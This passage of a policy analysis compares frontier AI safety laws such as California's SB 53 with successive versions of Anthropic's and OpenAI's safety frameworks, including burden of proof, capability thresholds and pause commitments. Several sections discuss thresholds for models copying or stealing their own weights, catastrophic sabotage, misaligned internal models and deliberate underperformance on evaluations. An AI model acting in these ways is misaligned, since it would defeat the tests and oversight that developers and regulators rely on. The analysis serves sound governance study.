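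Under a power to block models, by contrast, a model can go ahead unless an official objects, so the government has to find a reason to object, and inconclusive evidence favours release. The SAFE AI Act combines this power with government standards that a model must meet, so the burden of proof would depend on how the regulator writes those standards. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is a Republican, which makes it the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

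The FRONTIER Act also began as a bipartisan bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the original on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. It combined transparency duties with independent audits under uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan later revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

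SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft from Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

A weaker federal law could therefore leave less protection than there is now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made this criticism of a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. Hashim argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

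### Should the law set a standard?

Supporters of SB 53's approach argue that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, proposed "trust but verify". Because companies have most of the expertise, they would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies would check their claims.

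Singer and colleagues defend this as an answer to what they call an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious harm. In their view, a law like SB 53 produces the evidence lawmakers will need to write a better one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised SB 1047, was one of the report's advisers.

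The history of testing partly supports this argument. If a law had set a limit of 10% on the software-flaw test that GPT-4 Turbo took, the model would have qualified as safe on the first team's result, because those testers had missed most of what it could do. Companies could also train their models to pass whatever test the law named. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues for keeping the law limited, though it says the law's value depends on how California carries it out and whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

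Critics reply that disclosing a danger doesn't protect anyone from it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the law a good first step. But it objects that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use. This is correct unless the company's framework promises to reduce such a risk, in which case the law requires it to keep that promise. A company can avoid this duty by leaving the promise out of its framework.

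The two sides also disagree about whether SB 53 lets anyone verify what companies claim. Singer and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims, while ARI finds no verification mechanism in the law. The text mostly supports ARI. California receives incident reports and summaries, hears from whistleblowers and can sue, but SB 53 gives no official the power to test a model or require an audit. An official who read that Larch had no successes would have no routine way to learn how hard the testers had tried. SB 813 and AB 1405 fill part of this gap, which suggests that California's lawmakers also thought the original law required too little checking.

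Political opinion moved towards binding standards after the incidents of 2026. In a September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for enforceable standards set by government, "not AI companies". Newsom had vetoed a bill with a standard for unreasonable risk, but two years later he promoted recommendations for state-set baselines. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the final chapter in American AI law.

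Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ball both worked on the Carnegie report before joining companies that these rules would cover. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and Ball is at OpenAI. The argument about uncertain evidence doesn't depend on who makes it. But companies clearly benefit from a law that lets them choose their own standard, so it is reasonable to ask the law's defenders what evidence would persuade them that it was time for a common one.

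A legislature could also close SB 53's largest gap without deciding how much risk is acceptable, by requiring each framework to specify a confidence level and what the company will do when tests are inconclusive. Larch's developer could still choose 90% or 99%, and a rule that favours release. But it would have to publish both choices before it had the results, and the Attorney General could enforce them.

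## How Anthropic's documents changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) now describes a stricter standard of proof than it did in 2023, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet it. Since February 2026, the policy has recommended that all frontier developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone, and the same revision dropped the company's commitment to pause.

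In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) that the Midas Project considers the framework much thinner than the RSP.

| Document | What triggers a duty | If the evidence is inconclusive | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0, September 2023 | A model reaches a set result on tests chosen in advance | The tests decide, with a buffer for further scaling | To pause if it can't put the required safeguards in place |
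| RSP 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Anthropic can't make "an affirmative case" that a model is far enough from a threshold | It adds the safeguards | Not to train or deploy a dangerous model unless safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" |
| Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | A model reaches one of the framework's risk tiers | Anthropic has discretion, according to Gallagher | To follow the approach to risk that it describes |
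| RSP 3.0, February 2026 | A model reaches one of four thresholds | Anthropic decides, and explains its view in a Risk Report | To keep its current safeguards, set public goals and report on risk |
| RSP 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but with two thresholds redefined | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0, plus outside review if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it |

### From preset tests to an affirmative case

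The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic specified in advance the tests that would determine when a model needed the next level's safeguards. The tests were meant to give early warning, with a buffer for a further sixfold increase in scale.

The buffer did not work well. In a review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Some tests also omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.

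Version 2.0 dropped the numerical buffer and the preset tests. According to Anthropic's changelog, the company instead required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". Larch, the invented model that failed all 30 of its biology trials, would not have set off a preset alarm. Under version 2.0, it would have needed stronger safeguards before release, because its failures don't show that it is below a 5% threshold, let alone far below.

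Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though it had not shown that the risk was high either. A rule-out trigger is supposed to work this way, and Anthropic had written one into its policy nine months before the EU published its Code.

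The same versions loosened other parts of the policy. In 2023, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help triggered stricter safeguards, but from version 2.0 it triggered only more testing and faster preparation. Version 2.2, which took effect in the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic described this as a minor revision, but a company that could keep out criminals but not a skilled employee could now meet a standard it would have had trouble meeting before. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft of the model.

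The pause also had an exception from the start, which later became broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the research group GovAI, traces the change. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, the exception applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act, but could lower its own safeguards in the meantime.

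### A separate document for the law

The Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to Anthropic, it sorts model capabilities into tiers for these risks and describes how the company mitigates them, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It is Anthropic's framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP remains voluntary.

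California can penalise Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but not merely for breaking the RSP. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. If that is right, the state could penalise Anthropic for skipping an assessment that the framework describes, but would struggle to show that a model that reached a tier needed a particular safeguard before release.

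SB 53's ban on misleading statements may still give the RSP some legal weight. If Anthropic reported under the RSP that it monitored all internal use of a model when it actually monitored half, that could count as a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it appeared in. A promise that Anthropic made sincerely and later dropped would be much harder to challenge.

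Gallagher calls the result a dual-track system, in which the detailed promises are voluntary and the binding ones are vague. She thinks Anthropic tried to commit to as little as possible under the law. Anthropic instead says it wants the RSP to set out what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law, and to stay focused on the most extreme risks. Version 3.0 also states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, not as any statute defines it.

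The documents do differ in scope, as Anthropic says. Version 3 of the RSP no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations, according to Williams and Freund, whereas the compliance framework covers all of them. But this doesn't explain why the binding document makes weaker promises about the risks that both cover. Anthropic had also given a different impression when it endorsed SB 53, listing accountability for "the commitments made in their frameworks" among the bill's requirements and naming the RSP as an example of the practices the bill would formalise.

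Gallagher's charge is a weaker explanation of why Anthropic removed the pause from the RSP two months after publishing the compliance framework. Anthropic could have removed it even if the RSP had been its SB 53 framework, because the law lets companies loosen their own rules. But because Anthropic used a separate document, California couldn't enforce the pause while it lasted and can't directly enforce the promises in version 3.

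### A strong argument, but only as a recommendation

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The wording below follows version 3.4.

| Threshold | What every developer should argue | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic training in making known types of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones |
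| Replacing the rare experts needed for new types of such weapons | The same, even for well-resourced attackers | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers |
| AI systems with enough access and ability that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | The systems will not carry out such sabotage | Report their abilities, tendencies, monitoring and level of risk |
| Automated AI research | Neither users, malicious employees nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests and Risk Reports |

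The sabotage row has the most cautious trigger. Its recommendation applies once sabotage is plausible, even if nobody has shown that a model could sabotage its developer. Anthropic accepts that the argument may at first be simple and rely on what the model can't do, but expects it to need evidence about monitoring and the model's tendencies as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

As guidance for the industry, this comes close to a full affirmative justification. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. But the policy doesn't define "strong" with a probability or a confidence level, and Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

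Anthropic makes much weaker promises about its own conduct. It expects to meet the recommended standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it cannot by itself guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out its own plan.

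Version 3.0 also removed a duty that Anthropic might soon have had to meet. Under version 2.2, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a misaligned model and explained how it had mitigated them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and the duty.

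Later versions kept redefining the thresholds. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Because the newer threshold requires more help from the model but less damage, a model could cross either one without crossing the other.

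### What competitors do now decides when Anthropic must wait

Appendix A of the RSP contains the only situations in which Anthropic still commits to delaying a model.

- If it has a model that counts as "highly capable", or will have one imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
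- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In the first situation, Anthropic accepts something close to the burden of proof in drug regulation, except that Anthropic judges its own argument. The commitment covers development as well as release, so in that respect it is stricter than the EU Code's full assessment, which is due just before a model enters the market.

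But neither of the first two commitments applies when the race is close and one rival is careless. Suppose Larch's developer has two competitors at about its own level, one with excellent safeguards and one with hardly any. The developer has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so Appendix A doesn't require it to wait. Anthropic gives this kind of situation as its reason for revising the policy.

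Appendix A also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under version 2, strict safeguards were the default, and Anthropic could relax its own only if it found that a rival was moving ahead without them. Under version 3, as Williams and Freund explain, it starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Companies keep much of their work secret, so the evidence about them will often be inconclusive, and this now favours going ahead rather than caution, as it did under version 2. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies, and will have to use its judgement.

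Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, though the company had always been free to pause.

### What Risk Reports and outside reviewers add

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all released models, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Each report describes the threats, test results and safeguards, then estimates the remaining risk. It must also state whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the standard it recommends to the industry.

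This gives outsiders much more to dispute than an ordinary system card does. The old policy didn't require Anthropic to publish an overall judgement of how dangerous all its models were, including ones the public can't use. Anthropic must also report any changes to its safeguards since the last report, and any goals it has missed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. These goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to try not to lower them simply because it can't reach them.

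A Risk Report ends with a different decision from the one the old policy called for. Anthropic must explain whether, and why, it believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits", and no fixed level of risk rules out release. A developer with a 1% limit had to hold Larch back when the remaining risk of losing control came to 1.8%, but one that weighs risks against benefits may release it if it thinks that, say, faster medical research is worth that risk.

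The policy also lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must describe the benefits of continuing, which can include Anthropic's ability to contribute to safety research and policy, so the company's position as a leading developer can count in favour of a release. In these cases, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

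Because Anthropic signed the EU Code, it must find a model's risks acceptable before putting the model on the EU market, regardless of its RSP.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days after recognising them to publish an analysis, so its staff may have used the model for weeks by the time the analysis comes out.

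Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions, or if the Trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They must also be shown nearly everything, apart from what the company has to withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish their disagreements, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. But they can't stop a release. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict may arrive after the decision on release. METR, which reviewed part of the August 2026 report, agreed that the risk from misalignment was low but thought the evidence was far from adequate to rule it out confidently.

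Access to the unredacted report within Anthropic has narrowed slightly. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has promised it to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest, because some details are highly sensitive.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company paused, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He added that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

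Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 and had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, gives the most detailed defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that he wanted frameworks to push companies to build safeguards and to try out practices that governments could later require, and that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal. He thinks the old RSP succeeded in pushing for safeguards with ASL-3, because it got many teams to work together on making the models hard to trick.

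Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. People generally understood the RSP to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, potentially for years. Anthropic's announcement of version 3 makes a similar point, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

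Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" when Anthropic assessed its models, because the opposite finding could have halted the company's work. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he expects being honest to be easier in a Risk Report, which only has to describe the risk, than in a safety case, which has to conclude that the company has met a standard.

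Karnofsky also argues that a pause would not have worked as a warning. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He calls this a "grey zone", in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, and he expects companies to spend a long time in it. He thinks that if Anthropic paused there, it would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

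Karnofsky's argument is against rule-out wording itself when only one company adopts it. A rule-out trigger is meant to hold a model back in this zone, but he argues that doing so alone greatly harms the careful company and does little to benefit everyone else.

Karnofsky's point about pressure is convincing, but it doesn't show that removing the consequences was the right remedy. Any rule that makes a finding bad for a company gives the company a reason to avoid that finding. Drug companies have a similar reason to play down side effects, and the usual remedy is to have someone outside the company judge the evidence. Anthropic agrees that this would be best for AI too, but says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews.

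Critics mostly object to what the change implies about the company's promises. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. On this view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. The commenter recalls more than a dozen occasions on which employees described the RSP as binding the company in advance, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens. Another commenter writes that people chose careers based on the promise.

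Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and wishes the original RSP had done less to create it. He replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, that his own writing had discussed escape clauses, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. This answers the accusation of bad faith better than the objection. The summary of version 2.2 called the RSP "a public commitment", and readers had to find a footnote to learn that it depended on competitors. Anthropic has also revised the policy more often since then, with five versions between February and July 2026 compared with four in the previous two and a half years.

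METR's Chris Painter liked the new reports and roadmaps but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a threshold that forces a decision, a company can accept a little more risk each time. Williams and Freund also expect a report admitting unacceptable risk to attract less attention than a pause would. They still came to see the revision more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and thought it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not keep.

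They add that if the problem is collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since argued in a policy proposal that Congress should not override state laws without a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as its own proposal for catastrophic risks. Hashim nevertheless considered the draft bill Anthropic circulated later that year weak.

### What crossing the AI research threshold triggers

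These changes affected the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic says it has crossed. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Since version 3.1, there have been two ways to meet it. Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company could "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that AI research plausibly explains.

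Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard, and making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily meet it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of models grows 9-fold. Two such years in one would mean growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Version 3.4 made the standard stricter. If progress would have slowed to 3-fold growth a year without AI's help, but AI kept it at 9-fold, then AI doubled the rate of progress, because 9-fold growth is two successive 3-fold increases. That was arguably enough under version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI made a significant contribution. If that pace was 9-fold growth a year, the threshold is now 81-fold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect AI progress that speeds itself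 up, whereas a steady pace may continue without accelerating. The revision is still substantive, because the same evidence could meet the threshold under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The words "or expect" let the threshold apply before anyone had measured a doubling.

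Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to the plan in the last row of the table of thresholds. The company will fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It will also test its models' alignment systematically and try to become better at defeating its own safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to pause or, outside the situations in Appendix A, to make a strong argument that the next model is safe.

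It is less clear whether the finding makes an outside review compulsory. That duty depends on whether a particular model is "highly capable", but Anthropic's statement was about its pace of progress and future models, so it could argue that none of its current models qualifies. In the summary of its plan, Anthropic promises review by at least one outside party at this threshold. According to a footnote, however, the summary adds nothing to the detailed rules, which require review only for heavily redacted reports or when the Trust requests it.

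Version 3.0 took its threshold from Anthropic's interpretation of AI R&D-5, the higher of the two research thresholds in version 2.2. Declaring that a model had crossed that threshold would have had much greater consequences under the old policy. Karnofsky wrote that it would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Anthropic might have used the escape clause instead, but only by identifying a competitor without equivalent safeguards.

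The November statement gives Karnofsky some support. Anthropic announced, on the basis of a forecast, that it had crossed its most serious threshold. It would have had strong reasons to avoid saying this when such an announcement could have stopped its work, but this one left it free to continue. This is only one case, however, and a company that is selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things.

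## How the documents of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI changed

Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has both a voluntary framework and a separate compliance framework. In the compliance framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what would change its mind. But the main capability thresholds in that framework come almost word for word from the voluntary one. Google DeepMind and Meta have extended their frameworks to more kinds of danger but weakened their pledges to pause. xAI has numerical thresholds, but they have no clear effect on release.

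### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI rated each model with and without safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

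The framework let a model go ahead only if it had a good rating, which looks like rule-out wording. But it based the ratings on tests and had no rule for unclear results. Larch, the invented model that failed all 30 of its biology trials, would probably have been rated low risk and gone on sale.

The framework set stricter rules for the most dangerous models. If a model's risk was critical before safeguards, OpenAI needed "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned well enough not to start critical-risk tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. OpenAI would continue work on the model's capabilities only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. Both rules put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed. They date from five months before the Seoul summit, so OpenAI did not get this kind of wording from the three instruments.

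### The April 2025 rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four ratings with two thresholds, High and Critical. Before deployment, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

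The thresholds moved in both directions.

| What the model can do | 2023 version | 2025 version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal its own weights past OpenAI's current security | Critical | No threshold, but OpenAI studies related abilities | Looser |
| Do AI research without human help | Critical, for example if it finds and confirms a way to double computing efficiency | Critical if it is a superhuman researcher, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | Looser |
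| Find and exploit unknown software flaws | Critical if it can do so in all software projects | Critical if it can do so in many well-protected critical systems | Stricter |
| Persuade people as effectively as someone who changes a whole country | High | Outside the framework | Looser |

These changes are substantive because the same evidence can lead to different decisions. In 2023, a model's ability to steal its own weights would have stopped further development unless OpenAI had sufficient safeguards, but in 2025 this ability alone would not. The stricter cyber threshold mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. That is good evidence that it could attack many protected systems,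 but falls far short of showing that it could do so in all software. Astra could still have met the 2023 threshold in another way, by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack given only a goal.

#### Larch under the new rules

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, with preset scores that indicate the model may have reached a threshold. If the model scores below these, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, "may conclude" that it lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. The group can ask for more thorough tests but doesn't have to. Larch, with no successes, could go on sale without safeguards, so OpenAI's trigger is a rule-in trigger.

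OpenAI is more cautious in other passages. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to take this uncertainty into account. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI proposes finding a testing method that overcomes this or using a "conservative upper bound" on what the model could have scored. For Larch, that bound would be at least the 9.5% that chance alone allows, which is above the 5% threshold. But OpenAI offers this only as a "potential response" to deliberate underperformance, so it would not apply if the developer had run too few trials.

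Once a model has reached High, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards work. It prepares a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and what the evidence cannot show. The advisory group can recommend deployment only if it is confident that the safeguards are good enough. Otherwise, it can ask for more evaluation or find them inadequate. As with the invented mixed clause earlier, the burden of proof falls on the developer only after someone has decided that the model is dangerous.

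The 2025 version also gives OpenAI more ways to argue that a model will not cause severe harm through misalignment. OpenAI can argue that the model cannot act on its own, has good values, follows instructions, is under reliable oversight, or lacks the access it would need. The 2023 version required evidence of alignment, which nobody knows how to provide for a very capable model. The arguments about oversight and access can hold even if the model is misaligned. This makes the new standard more realistic, though OpenAI chooses which argument to rely on.

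*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch, called the new version "clearly better" but underspecified. Its main complaint is that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean 80% confidence or 99.9%. The review welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, a danger the old version had barely addressed.

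#### Competitors and outside checks

OpenAI's 2025 version added a marginal-risk clause. Under this clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The burden of proof is therefore on OpenAI, because its safeguards stay in place if it cannot tell what a rival has done. Anthropic's policy, in contrast, now favours going ahead when evidence about rivals is unclear.

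OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside checks. In 2023, it promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations, at intervals set by its advisory group or when OpenAI's leadership or board asked. In 2025, it promised to work with outside testers if suitable ones were available and it decided that a model needed deeper testing. Under both versions, the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

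### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document as a way of applying the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new document is OpenAI's complete framework under SB 53, but only a public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the EU Code requires. The AI Office can see that framework in full.

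Most of its thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework. For CBRN weapons, Tier 2 repeats that framework's High threshold for biology and chemistry, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold. The cyber tiers also follow the older wording closely, with some additions and examples. A model would almost certainly reach one of these tiers if it crossed the corresponding old threshold, and not otherwise.

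The definition of harm did change. The compliance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. If OpenAI had based its tiers on the lower figure, some of them would probably start at weaker abilities. Helping someone kill 60 people with a simple poison would fall within the new definition, but the description of Tier 2 is the same as it was when the definition started at thousands. OpenAI has adopted the law's definition without changing the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

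#### Compared with the EU Code

The sections on accepting risk follow the Code much more closely.

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Measure 4.1 requires an appropriate safety margin | OpenAI uses "appropriate safety margins" and has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out |
| Decision | Measure 4.2 lets a company proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable | OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, and may deploy it if the risk is acceptable |
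| Written case | Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification | OpenAI documents a justification |
| When the case would fail | Measure 7.2 requires the foreseeable conditions | OpenAI includes the foreseeable conditions |

The sentence about being "unable to rule out" a threshold is the closest OpenAI comes to rule-out wording. Under it, OpenAI would treat Larch as having reached the 5% threshold because it could not rule that out. But the sentence describes what OpenAI has done in some cases, "out of an abundance of caution", and does not commit it to doing so again. If OpenAI released Larch without safeguards, it could say it had only given an example. The decision ultimately depends on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

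In August 2026, OpenAI did apply the stricter approach to Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, though it had no proof of this at that stage. OpenAI was therefore tightening security and pausing activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. It presented this as a step under its Preparedness Framework, but the framework's 2025 text doesn't require the company to act on such doubt, so its practice was stricter than either document.

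One of OpenAI's two deployment rules stops a model if its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the other allows deployment if the risk is within them. Neither rule clearly applies if OpenAI cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.2 closes this gap for models sold in the EU, but in California the Attorney General would have to argue from OpenAI's own wording.

OpenAI's promise to document a justification may therefore matter more in California than in Europe. The duty to do so comes from the EU Code, and SB 53 doesn't require it. But SB 53 does require OpenAI to follow its own framework, which includes the promise and doesn't limit it to the EU. If OpenAI deployed a covered model without any written justification, California could argue that it had broken its framework and seek a fine.

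OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the justification, so the state might not learn that it was missing or weak. The framework also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how large the safety margin must be, so a short document with poor reasons might still comply. In the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI already required an assessment of remaining risk for models above High and promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments. The main addition is the list of conditions under which the justification would fail, which the company can use to check a model after release.

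#### What is missing

OpenAI's compliance framework lists harmful manipulation as one of its four risks but has no table of tiers for it, although the EU Code requires at least one measurable tier for each risk. OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by monitoring a model in use rather than testing it beforehand. Monitoring can reveal coordinated campaigns, which are often visible only across many accounts, but it happens too late to inform the decision to release the model.

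OpenAI's 2023 framework defined four levels of persuasion risk. In its first worked example, OpenAI holds back a model with "high" persuasion until safeguards reduce the risk. The 2025 version dropped the category because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The 2026 document includes manipulation again, possibly because of the EU Code, but sets no threshold that could stop a release.

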